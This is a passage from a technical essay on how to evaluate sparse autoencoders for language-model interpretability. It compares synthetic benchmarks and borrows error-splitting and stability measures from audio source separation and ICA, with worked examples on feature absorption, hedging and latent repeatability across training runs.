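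This fits an experiment in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more. The Matching Pursuit SAEs then explained more variance but had lower MCC and F1, while every other kind of SAE explained less variance. With more than three steps, Claude's multi-step encoder also tended to explain more variance but track the features less well. This may also be relevant to Nelson and colleagues' iSAE-ME, whose five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions of Pythia's activations but the least repeatable latents.

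### A harder test in 100 dimensions

The synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, has a simpler structure but packs the features much more tightly, with 3,200 in 100 dimensions. Each feature is active independently of the others, and an average of 20 are active at once. The SAEs had favorable settings, with as many latents as features and a target of 20 active latents.

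The researchers ran two versions. In the first, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features at a cosine cut-off of 0.8. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200), even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

In the second version, the feature frequencies had a long tail, from about 6% of inputs down to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other SAEs only 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance.

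These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. If TopK's 43% were the most frequent features, they would account for about 99% of activations in the data, and the most frequent 8% would account for about 55%. So TopK may have missed little that matters for a typical input, although a rare feature could be what a safety researcher is looking for. The other SAEs missed a large part whether we count features or activations.

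TopK's success is surprising because its main assumption is false here. It uses exactly 20 latents on every input, whereas the true number varies, mostly between 11 and 29. BatchTopK lets this number vary but did far worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

They also call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on a real language model a TopK SAE with randomly fixed parts scored nearly as well as a fully trained one. I don't think that follows. They themselves argue that those scores can't show whether an SAE has found real features, so the scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

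### Comparing the difficulty of the two tests

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a rough way to compare the tests. If k out of N features are active and we know their directions, the number of dimensions we need to work out the feature values is about

k ln(N/k)

multiplied by a constant that depends on the method and the data.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
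| --- | --- | --- |
| Features, N | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Active at once, k | 34 | 20 |
| k ln(N/k) | 210 | 101.5 |
| Dimensions available | 768 | 100 |
| Typical cosine with the nearest other feature | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Dependence between features | Hierarchy, exclusion and weak correlation | None |

For any constant between 1 and about 3.6, SynthSAEBench has enough dimensions and the other test has too few. In the other test, even someone who knew all 3,200 directions might therefore be unable to tell which features were active on a given input.

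We can't tell from the rule whether the directions themselves can be learned, because training can average over millions of inputs. TopK's 99.9% shows that they can, even in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues scored only the directions, so we don't know how often TopK's latents were active at the right times.

It is hard to say which test is closer to a language model, because difficulty depends partly on how many features are active at once, and nobody knows that number for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. If 34 of those billion features were active, k ln(N/k) would be about 585, a quarter of the number of dimensions, and the problem would be about as hard as the benchmark. If 150 were active, it would be about 2,357, slightly more than the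 number of dimensions, and the problem would be about as hard as the one in 100 dimensions.

This weakens Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that the benchmark is a minimum standard. They reason that an SAE that fails when features really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument holds only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, and they acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, their overlap or their correlations realistically.

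### Why the tests disagree about Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and among the last in the other. The obvious explanation is the hierarchy. On hierarchical data, an ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent by merging "animal" into its "dog" latent and leaving the "animal" latent off whenever there is a dog. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "animal" latent misses every dog, a failure called feature absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, the early latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones, so an early "animal" latent has to be active for dogs too.

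When the features are unrelated and equally frequent, the early latents have no general concepts to learn. A small group of latents that must reconstruct sums of 3,200 features by itself will probably do best by blending features, so the same training rule becomes a handicap.

But the data can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka came last again when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.644 for TopK, 0.441 for JumpReLU, 0.322 for BatchTopK and 0.309 for Matryoshka. With 100 active latents, TopK reached 0.825 and Matryoshka 0.375.

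The two studies differ in several other ways:

- **Competitors.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK, so the winner of one study is missing from the other.
- **Scores.** With 20 active latents, BatchTopK and Matryoshka are nearly tied on directions in both studies (0.753 and 0.746 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's). Matryoshka's clear advantage there is in F1, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure.
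- **Width.** An SAE with 4,096 latents would have to use each latent for four features on average to cover all 16,384, and a direction shared equally between four orthogonal features has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. TopK's average of 0.825 therefore suggests that Korznikov and colleagues used many more latents.
- **Training.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed part of the Matryoshka loss because the usual version left many latents almost inactive, especially when few were allowed to be active.

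BatchTopK also scored far lower in Korznikov and colleagues' rerun than in the original study, so much of the disagreement probably comes from training and scoring rather than from the Matryoshka design. Training the same SAEs with each study's settings and computing both scores would settle this.

The SynthSAEBench result also comes close to an inverse crime, because the data resemble the SAE's own design. The Matryoshka SAE was trained to reconstruct the input separately from its first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The hierarchy in the data has 128 roots, 512 features on the second level and 2,048 on the third. The first group therefore has exactly as many latents as there are roots, and the roots are also the 128 most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking with a deeper hierarchy, but it also had 128 roots. A version with 300 roots, or with no hierarchy,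 would be more informative.

The design has some independent support. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on language models these SAEs were better than standard ones at detecting and erasing labelled concepts, with slightly worse reconstruction. That matches the pattern on SynthSAEBench, although detecting a concept isn't the same as recovering a feature.

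A more basic bias is that both synthetic tests use data built as sparse sums of directions, so even a perfect score would not show whether real networks represent information this way.

### Board games

To avoid that bias, researchers need a trained network and some independent knowledge of what it represents. Board games can provide that knowledge. A network that learns to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves is never given the board position, but anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the moves. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested SAEs this way using chess and Othello, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* A reference feature might be "there is a knight on F3", and the test is whether some latent is active in exactly the positions where that is true.

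The activations here come from ordinary training, and nobody has forced them to be sparse sums, so the data involve no inverse crime. But we don't know whether the network uses our categories. Suppose it represents the pieces on a square as "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it is, and the SAE recovers this perfectly. If black and white are equally common on that square, only half the pieces that activate the "mine" latent are black, and the latent misses half the black pieces. Its F1 for "black" would be 0.5 despite the perfect recovery.

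The reference list is also incomplete. A network may represent threats, openings or the strength of a player, and a latent for one of these would match nothing on the list. So a board-game test can't establish that an unmatched latent is spurious, though it can still reveal that an SAE has missed a listed feature such as the position of a knight. And a board game has far fewer concepts than ordinary text, so success there is weak evidence that SAEs would work on a large language model.

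### Networks with built-in circuits

Researchers can also decide in advance what the network will compute. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Gupta, Garriga-Alonso and others, consists of small transformers trained to follow chosen algorithms. The training assigns each step of an algorithm to particular components of the network, which together form a circuit. A method for finding circuits should then identify those components.

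Planting circuits in a network gives researchers firmer knowledge of it than training it on a board game does, because they determine how the network works and not just what it should know. The planted circuits are somewhat less realistic, though, because ordinary training might not produce such tidy ones. A method that assumes each step has its own component would also have an unfair advantage.

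Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that InterpBench isn't directly applicable to SAEs. We can know that a component stores an intermediate result without knowing which direction in its activations represents each possible value, and an SAE is supposed to find those directions. Researchers could presumably also train a network to use chosen directions, but the more of its representation they prescribe, the more it resembles synthetic data.

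### Dictionaries made from labels

In an ordinary language model, researchers can use labels to estimate the directions for a narrow task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this in 2024 for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". According to Chanin, they built supervised dictionaries for this task as a reference for SAEs.

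The simplest way to make such a dictionary is to average activations. The direction for each label, such as "the repeated name is John", is the average activation over sentences with that label minus the average over all sentences. If the labels describe everything that varies and their effects add up, each activation is close to the overall average plus the directions for its labels. We can check this by replacing the real activation with that sum and seeing whether the model still answers "Mary".

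This test uses activations from a real language model, so it is more realistic than the others, at least for one kind of sentence. But the directions are estimates, like Zhu's abundance maps for hyperspectral images. Both the supervised dictionary and the SAE assume that the activation is a sum of directions, and if that assumption is wrong, their results can match and both be wrong. The check with the model's answers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because several decompositions could preserve the same answer.

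Averages also go wrong when labels occur together. Suppose two concepts have orthogonal directions a and b of equal strength, and b is present in 90% of the texts with a but only 10% of the texts without it. Subtracting the average of the texts without a from the average of those with it gives

a + (0.9 − 0.1)b = a + 0.8b

which has a cosine of only 0.78 with a. An SAE that had found a exactly would lose points against this reference. If b is equally common in both sets of texts, it cancels out and the difference is a.

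It therefore helps to control which concepts occur together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* matches latents to labels such as topic and sentiment, and varies how strongly the labels are correlated in its texts. Researchers can establish the reference on balanced texts, then raise the correlation and see whether the latents start to mix the concepts. The labels can be defined without assuming that the network uses directions, so they carry less risk of an inverse crime than a supervised dictionary does. But a reader's idea of "positive sentiment" may correspond to several features in the network, and then even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it.

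### Adding features to real activations

None of these tests is quite like WSJ0-2mix, the speech dataset in which both voices are real and only the mixing is artificial. A similar test for SAEs would add a new direction to real activations on certain tokens and check whether an SAE trained on the result finds it. This is a suggestion, not an established benchmark. The SAE would have to separate the planted feature from whatever the network really represents, so the background wouldn't depend on anyone's theory of features.

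The researchers would still choose the planted feature's strength and frequency, and if they made it strong and common, almost any SAE would find it. They could instead plant many features across a range of strengths and frequencies, and report the weakest and rarest that each SAE recovers. Some of these features should be active only alongside a concept the network already represents, since SynthSAEBench suggests that SAEs have particular trouble with features that depend on one another.

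## Separating the kinds of error

A correlation or a cosine measures how far a recovered source is from the true one, but not what kind of error separates them. Suppose two methods extract the vocals from a song, and their results are equally far from the original vocals. One result still has a faint guitar in it, while the other has no guitar but has a burbling noise that the method introduced. Audio researchers measure these errors separately, usually with BSS Eval, a toolbox that implements the measures Vincent and colleagues published in 2006.

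### Projecting onto the true sources

BSS Eval requires the true sources but not the mixing matrix or any knowledge of the separation method, so it works for overcomplete mixtures and nonlinear methods, where the Amari index doesn't.

The toolbox treats a recording of T samples as a vector with T entries. In the simplest case, it splits an estimate ŝ of the source s₁ as follows:

1. Project ŝ onto s₁. The result is the multiple of s₁ closest to ŝ, which is the target part.
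2. Project ŝ onto all the true sources together, which gives the weighted sum of them closest to ŝ. Subtracting the target part leaves the interference.
3. If the microphone noise is known, add it to the sources and project again. The difference from the previous step is the noise part.
4. Whatever remains is the artefact part, which no weighted sum of the sources and the noise can reproduce.

These parts are at right angles to one another, so their energies (sums of squares) add up to the energy of ŝ. The main scores are ratios of energies in decibels:

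SDR = 10 log₁₀ (‖target‖² / ‖interference + noise + artefact‖²)
SIR = 10 log₁₀ (‖target‖² / ‖interference‖²)
SAR = 10 log₁₀ (‖target + interference + noise‖² / ‖artefact‖²)

SDR is the signal-to-distortion ratio of earlier sections, and the other two are the ratios to interference and to artefacts. For example, let s₁, s₂ and a be orthogonal signals of length one, where a is unrelated to either source, and suppose there is no noise. If

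ŝ = 0.9s₁ + 0.3s₂ + 0.3a

then the energies are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09. The SDR is 10 log₁₀(0.81/0.18) = 6.5 dB, the SIR is 10 log₁₀(0.81/0.09) = 9.5 dB, and the SAR is 10 log₁₀(0.90/0.09) = 10.0 dB.

The interference and the artefacts are equally strong here, but the SIR and SAR differ because the SAR counts interference in its numerator. Vincent and colleagues wanted the SAR to compare the artefacts with everything else in the output. As a result, if the weight of s₂ doubles to 0.6, the SDR falls to 2.6 dB but the SAR rises to 11.1 dB, even though the artefacts are unchanged.

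Vincent and colleagues tried the scores on short recordings of a cello, drums and a piano. With two instruments and two channels, ICA separated the cello with an SDR and an SIR of 26 dB and an SAR of 72 dB. Nearly all the error was interference, as expected, because a linear method can only output weighted sums of the sources. With three instruments in two channels, a method that assigned the sound at each moment and frequency to one instrument gave the cello an SDR of 2 dB, an SIR of 15 dB and an SAR of 3 dB, so most of the error was artefacts. SAEs are in the second situation, since they have more sources than measurements and a nonlinear encoder.

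If the true sources are correlated, the order of the projections matters, because the first step assigns everything the sources share to the target. Suppose s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and a method returns s₂ when we wanted s₁. The target part then has 81% of the output's energy, and the SIR is 6.3 dB even though the output is entirely the wrong source.

### Allowed distortions

A method may return the right voice with slightly less bass. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. Vincent and colleagues point out that such a change alters the timbre of a musical instrument but usually leaves speech intelligible. They therefore let the user choose which distortions to allow from four options: a constant change of volume, a constant filter, a volume that varies over time, and a filter that varies over time.

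The toolbox allows a filter by adding delayed copies of each source to the set it projects onto. A weighted sum of a recording and its delayed copies can boost or remove frequencies, so these changes count as part of the target. The toolbox allows a varying volume by adding copies of each source cut into short windows.

The choice of allowed distortions can matter more than the separation method. In another test, Vincent and colleagues separated the cello from a mixture with echoes. The same output had an SDR of −11 dB when they allowed only a change of volume and 6 dB when they allowed a filter. Allowing more distortions can never lower the SDR, because the larger set of vectors always contains one at least as close to ŝ. Allowing too few delays also makes some of the audible interference count as artefacts, while allowing too many makes artefacts count as interference.

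In *SDR*, Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers had been allowing far too much distortion of the source. Many papers used a version of the toolbox that allowed any constant filter with 512 taps, meaning any weighted sum of the source and 511 delayed copies. Le Roux and colleagues damaged a clean speech recording with a filter that kept only a couple of narrow frequency bands. The toolbox found a filter that removed similar frequencies from the true source, so the filtered source matched the damaged recording well and the SDR was 11.6 dB, which means the target had about 14 times the energy of the error. A score that allowed only a change of volume was −4.7 dB, which means the error had about three times the energy of the target.

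In effect, each method is compared with a different reference, adjusted to suit its own output. This made little difference to the scores of methods that already worked well. Le Roux and colleagues list both scores for seven systems on the speech dataset WSJ0-2mix, and the filter raised the SDR improvement by only 0.3 to 0.5 dB and didn't change the systems' ranking. But they note that papers often treated differences of 0.1 dB as evidence that one method was better than another.

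### The scale-invariant version

The stricter score is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR. It first finds the best volume for the true source,

α = ⟨ŝ, s⟩ / ‖s‖²

where ⟨ŝ, s⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. It then compares the rescaled source with the error:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀ (‖αs‖² / ‖ŝ − αs‖²)

Scale-invariant SDR (SI-SDR) is the original SDR with a constant change of volume as the only allowed distortion. If no distortion were allowed, a system could raise its score just by lowering the volume. For example, if a voice and a noise are orthogonal and equally strong, returning the mixture unchanged gives a plain signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. Returning it at half volume gives 3 dB, although the voice is no clearer.

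Le Roux and colleagues also redefine the other two ratios so that the target alone is in the numerator. The three ratios then satisfy

10^(−SI-SDR/10) = 10^(−SI-SIR/10) + 10^(−SI-SAR/10)

In the example, SI-SIR and SI-SAR are both 9.5 dB, and the identity becomes 0.222 = 0.111 + 0.111. Stronger interference no longer improves the artefact score.

SI-SDR contains the same information as a cosine. If c is the cosine between ŝ and s, the target has a share c² of the energy, so

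SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀ (c² / (1 − c²))

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an SI-SDR of 6.3 dB, and a cosine of 0.99 to 16.9 dB. Anyone who already reports the correlation between a latent and a feature would therefore learn little from the SI-SDR, and only splitting the error into interference and artefacts would add information.

Le Roux and colleagues doubt that the split is still useful for audio. Machine-learning systems can treat each moment of a recording differently, while BSS Eval usually makes one projection for the whole recording. Suppose two orthogonal voices are equally loud throughout, and a system returns the first voice for the first half of a recording and the second voice for the second half. Projecting the whole output gives each voice at half amplitude, so a quarter of the energy counts as target and a quarter as interference. The other half counts as artefacts, although the output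 contains only the two voices. Projecting each half of the recording separately would remove the artefacts. An SAE's latents also switch on and off from one input to the next, so the same difficulty will arise with SAEs.

### Directions and activations

We could try to split either a latent's decoder direction or its activations. Splitting the direction looks simpler, but it normally can't reveal artefacts when there are more features than dimensions. We would project the direction onto the true direction of its feature and then onto the span of all the true directions, and count whatever is left over as artefact. With that many features, the true directions normally span the whole space, so nothing is left over, even for a random direction. For example, any two of the three directions 120 degrees apart can be combined to produce any vector in their plane. A chemist with two compounds and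 1,951 channels doesn't have this problem, because two spectra span only a tiny part of the space.

A latent's activations over many inputs are more like a recording. If we run the SAE on n inputs, the latent's activations form a vector with n entries, and so do the true values of each feature. We can project the latent's vector onto the vector of the matching feature, and then onto the vectors of all the features together. The interference is the part of the error that a weighted sum of the feature vectors can reproduce, and the artefacts are the rest. We can choose n, unlike the number of dimensions in the network, which is fixed.

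The number of inputs, n, has to be much larger than the number of features, N. If part of a latent's activation is random and unrelated to any feature, some of it will still resemble a weighted sum of feature values by chance. The expected share of the random part's energy that does so is N/n. With the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, the share would be 82% for 20,000 inputs but 1.6% for a million.

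Févotte, Gribonval and Vincent (2005) warn in the *BSS_EVAL Toolbox User Guide* that the projection fails if the sources are linearly dependent. Features in a hierarchy could be. If every animal in the data is one of four kinds and all the features have the same strength, the values of "animal" equal the sum of the values of the four kinds. We can still measure the total interference by dropping the redundant feature before projecting, but we can't say which feature caused it.

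### Absorption and hedging

Feature absorption and hedging both mix one feature into the latent for another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example of absorption in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction and was about five times as active as the general latent would normally be, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that direction. Removing this component left the latent with no significant effect on whether the model could name the first letter.

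They reproduced the effect with four planted features of equal strength. A parent feature was active on 25% of inputs, and a child feature was active on 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE learned a parent latent that was active only when the child was absent. We can write its activation as

z = parent − child

which is 1 on 20% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Projecting z onto the parent feature gives 0.8 times the parent, with an average energy of 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16 per input. The total energy of z is 0.20, so the error has an energy of 0.04. It is entirely interference, because z is a weighted sum of the two features. The SIR is 10 log₁₀(0.16/0.04), or 6.0 dB.

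Hedging occurs when the child has no latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child with the same frequencies as above. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. If we ignore the encoder's offset, its activation is

z = parent + 0.25 child

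and the same calculation gives an SIR of 20.4 dB. Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs and hedging in narrower ones.

Precision and recall depend only on whether a latent is active, not on how strongly. The table compares absorption and hedging with two made-up cases. In the first, a latent misses its feature on a random fifth of the inputs where it should be active. In the second, a latent also responds, at a tenth of full strength, to a second feature, which is active on 20% of the inputs with the first feature and 10% of those without it.

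| Latent | SIR | SI-SAR | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | 6.0 dB | No artefacts | 1 | 0.80 |
| Hedging | 20.4 dB | No artefacts | 1 | 1 |
| Random misses | No interference | 6.0 dB | 1 | 0.80 |
| Weak response to another feature | 23.5 dB | No artefacts | 0.77 | 1 |

Absorption and random misses have the same precision and recall, but the split separates them completely. This is useful because a Matryoshka SAE might fix absorption, while random misses suggest a problem with the encoder or its threshold. Hedging doesn't affect precision or recall here, although the latent is too active whenever the child is present. In the last row, precision makes a very faint response look like a serious fault. The SIR shows how faint it is, but precision matters more to someone who uses the latent as an alarm that goes off at any activation above zero.

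The SIR squares the interference, which discards its sign. Reporting the weight of each interfering feature would preserve the sign. Here the child has a weight of −1 under absorption and +0.25 under hedging. A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption, but its small early groups of latents act like narrow SAEs and cause hedging. Because the two errors have opposite signs, they can offset each other. In a toy experiment in the hedging study, giving the early group a quarter of its usual weight in training made them roughly cancel out. But a negative weight doesn't prove absorption, because hedging can also produce one. Making two features less likely to occur together gave the study's single latent a negative component of the second feature.

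The number of active latents (L0) is another cause of interference. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that in SAEs trained on planted features, latents mix several features when L0 is too high or too low, and that the mixing decreases as L0 approaches the true value.

Splitting the activations can't detect every form of mixing. In the absorption experiment, the child latent is active exactly when the child feature is, so its activations have no error. But its decoder direction is the sum of the parent and child directions, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the child's direction, so we would have to compare the directions separately.

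### Gating and the choice of inputs

Because a latent's activation isn't a linear function of the features, the split can misclassify leakage from another feature. Suppose two unrelated features of equal strength are each active on 1% of inputs, and their directions overlap. A latent for the first feature has a threshold that keeps it off when only the second is active. When both are active, the overlap adds 0.2 to the latent's activation.

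The projection assigns about 1% of this error's energy to interference and 99% to artefacts, even though the second feature causes all of it. The error appears only when both features are active, which happens on about 1% of the inputs where the second one is active, and no multiple of the second feature's values fits that pattern well. The same thing happens, less extremely, with the recording that switches between voices.

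We can avoid this by projecting only over the inputs where the first feature is active. On those inputs the error is 0.2 times the second feature, so all of it counts as interference. The figures for absorption and hedging in the table don't change, because nothing is active on the other inputs in those examples. We would still need precision, or the share of the latent's energy on the other inputs, to detect when the latent activates without the feature.

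This requires more data for rare features. A feature that is active on 0.05% of inputs appears only 500 times in a million. If we project onto all 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, 500 active inputs are far too few, and the artefact part may vanish again. Collecting ten times as many active inputs as there are features in the projection, or 163,840, would take about 330 million inputs. Generating them at the benchmark's speed would take 18 minutes, not counting the time to run the SAE.

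Absorption can also produce artefacts. If the child's strength is 0.5 on half of the inputs where it is active and 1.5 on the other half, and the parent latent still switches off completely, the child's strength no longer matches the activation missing from the latent. About 24% of the error's energy then counts as artefacts, although absorption is still the cause. We could make all of the error count as interference again by adding a second vector for each feature, with a 1 wherever the feature is active and a 0 elsewhere.

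Adding such on/off vectors is an allowed distortion in Vincent and colleagues' sense, and the choice of which distortions to allow affects the scores, as it does with audio filters. Suppose an SAE with a sparsity penalty reduces feature values of 2 and 4 to 1 and 3. If the two values are equally common and we allow only a change of scale, the SDR is 16.9 dB. If we also allow a constant shift while the feature is active, the error is zero. Allowing the shift might suit someone who only wants to detect the feature, but perhaps not someone measuring its strength.

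The toolbox can also treat several sources as the target. Févotte and colleagues give the example of karaoke, where the target is every source except the voice. Researchers could use this option to score an SAE latent that represents a group of related features. But if they named both the parent and the child as targets, the absorbing parent latent would have no error, since its activation is a weighted sum of the two. As with filters, researchers should choose the targets before they see the results.

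### What SAE evaluations report instead

No published SAE evaluation seems to report this split. SynthSAEBench provides the true feature values needed to compute it, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the activations of individual latents only by precision, recall and F1. The survey by Shi and colleagues treats recovering directions and recovering feature values as separate tests, and cites Chanin's result that the two are best at different values of L0, but it doesn't divide the error in the feature values by cause.

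A similar gap exists when researchers use BSS Eval on a network's output. *XVAE-WMT* (2026) describes a network that separates heart sounds from lung sounds. It reports SDR, SIR and SAR for the separated sounds but uses other measures, such as how well the points form clusters, for the network's internal representation. It also averages the three ratios into a single score, which defeats the purpose of reporting them separately. For the cello that ICA separated, ratios of 26, 26 and 72 dB would average 41 dB, which is high mostly because a linear method can't produce artefacts.

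The closest published measure for SAEs is the effective interference of Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. For two latents with unit directions dᵢ and dⱼ and activations zᵢ and zⱼ, it is

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

An overlap between two directions therefore counts only if their latents are active together, and counts more if they are strongly active. Positive values add to the reconstruction's energy and negative values reduce it. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with separate encoder and decoder weights, the absolute values totaled roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy.

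Researchers can use this measure on any language model because they don't need to know the true features, but they can't use it to establish whether the latents are right. If two true features overlap and occur together, even a perfect SAE will have effective interference. In the absorption example, the parent and child latents are never active together, so their effective interference is zero even though the parent latent has an SIR of 6 dB. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that their measure doesn't describe interactions among the true features and is affected by absorption.

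Other researchers have built a separate test for each fault. To measure absorption in real models, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained linear probes to detect a word's first letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the usual latents missed. For these words, they checked whether one other latent, whose direction had a small component along the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their method probably underestimates the rate, because it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active.

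The test for hedging uses a projection much like BSS Eval's. Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training, while a copy without the new latents trains on the same text. An old latent that had been hedging should lose the component that now has its own latent. They take the difference between the old latents' directions in the two SAEs and project it onto the 64 new directions. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, 64 directions span only a small part of the space, so the projection doesn't automatically capture the whole change, as it would with a full dictionary. A random change would still have about a sixth of its length in that part, so they subtract a baseline measured with random directions. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but still above the baseline at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

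## Stability across repeated runs

Most of the scores described so far need known sources or features. When these are unknown, we can still run a method again and see whether it returns the same components. It often doesn't, because most ICA algorithms start from a random guess and improve it step by step, and a different guess can lead to a different result. SAE training has the same problem because it starts from random weights.

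### Clustering the results of many ICA runs

ICASSO is a software package for checking which ICA components are reliable. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, introduced it in 2003, and with Fabrizio Esposito they published a journal article on its use in neuroimaging in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Run ICA many times on the same recording. Each run uses a new random starting point, a resampled version of the data, or both. Resampling here means drawing time points at random, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset is as long as the old one.
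2. Pool the components from all the runs and compute the absolute correlation between every pair.
3. Put each component in a cluster of its own, then keep merging the two clusters with the highest average similarity. A sensible place to stop is when there are as many clusters as there are dimensions in the data.
4. Give each cluster a quality index, which is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all other components.
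5. From each tight cluster, take the most central component as the estimate of the source.

If σᵢⱼ is the absolute correlation between components i and j, the quality index of a cluster C is

I(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ σᵢⱼ (i and j both in C) − (1/(|C||C′|)) Σ σᵢⱼ (i in C, j in C′)

where C′ contains all the components outside the cluster. The index is 1 for an ideal cluster.

The index can be misleading because the first sum includes each component's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Suppose a cluster has one component from each of 15 runs, with correlations of 0.9 between them and 0.05 with everything else. Its average internal similarity is (15 × 1 + 210 × 0.9)/225 = 0.91, so its index is 0.86. A component that appeared in only one run and forms its own cluster has an internal similarity of 1 and an index of 0.95. Reports of the index should therefore always include the number of runs in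 which the component appeared.

Changing the starting point and resampling the data reveal different problems. If a component disappears when we change the starting point, the algorithm isn't converging on one answer. If it remains but then disappears when we resample the data, it may depend on a few unusual moments in the recording.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the method on two minutes of magnetic recordings from 122 sensors around a person's head. They reduced the data to 20 dimensions and ran ICA 15 times from different starting points. The most reliable clusters included eye movements, the heartbeat, muscle activity from biting, and a digital watch. Another cluster ranked fourth each time they repeated this procedure, but they had no physiological explanation for it. A stable component can therefore be a real signal from outside the brain, or one that researchers can't explain.

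### Split halves and independent data

RELICA, a later method for EEG, repeats ICA on resampled versions of one person's recording and clusters the results in a similar way. It also measures how closely each component's scalp map resembles the field of a single small source in the brain. This helps identify artifacts such as power-line interference, which can be very stable but usually has a scalp map that looks nothing like that of a brain source. EEG components become much more repeatable if, during preprocessing, we subtract each channel's average over the whole trial instead of its average just before the stimulus.

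Chemists who use PARAFAC often do a split-half analysis. They divide their samples in half, fit the model to each half, and compare the spectra, usually requiring a congruence of at least 0.95. The concentrations will differ because the samples do, but a compound's spectrum should be the same in both halves. If the chemist has assumed one compound too many, the extra component tends to fit noise, which differs between the halves. The test can also reject a real compound if it is present in only one half, so chemists have to choose the split carefully.

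Cut-offs like 0.95 are partly a matter of convention. Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* instead uses a statistical test to find which components from separate datasets, such as two halves of a recording or recordings from several people, match more closely than expected by chance.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) applied both ICASSO and this kind of test to word embeddings in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They used 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese, with each word represented as a list of 300 numbers. They ran ICA ten times per language and sorted the components into 300 clusters. The quality index exceeded 0.8 for only 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese, so most of the components from any single run were unreliable by this standard.

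They then took the best 118 components from each language, including 54 Japanese ones below the cut-off, and looked for matches between languages. They found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which covered all three languages, with themes such as religion, film and the army. This is stronger evidence than agreement between runs, because the embeddings for each language come from different text.

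### Retraining sparse autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on activations from Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They matched the latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matches and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

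Paulo and Belrose found that 58% of the latents in a typical SAE trained on Pythia had no counterpart in a second SAE. After they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were nonetheless easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with the latent it was paired with in another SAE.

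Song and colleagues propose the pairwise MCC, which is the usual MCC applied to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned one and a true one. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and reported a pairwise MCC of about 0.80 for TopK. Random directions would score about 0.15. They chose the settings with the highest pairwise MCC over three runs, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve rather than a typical SAE's score.

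Common latents were also more stable than rare ones. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the few that were active most often and 0.51 for the rarest. A language model rated how similar the explanations of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. The 83% of pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

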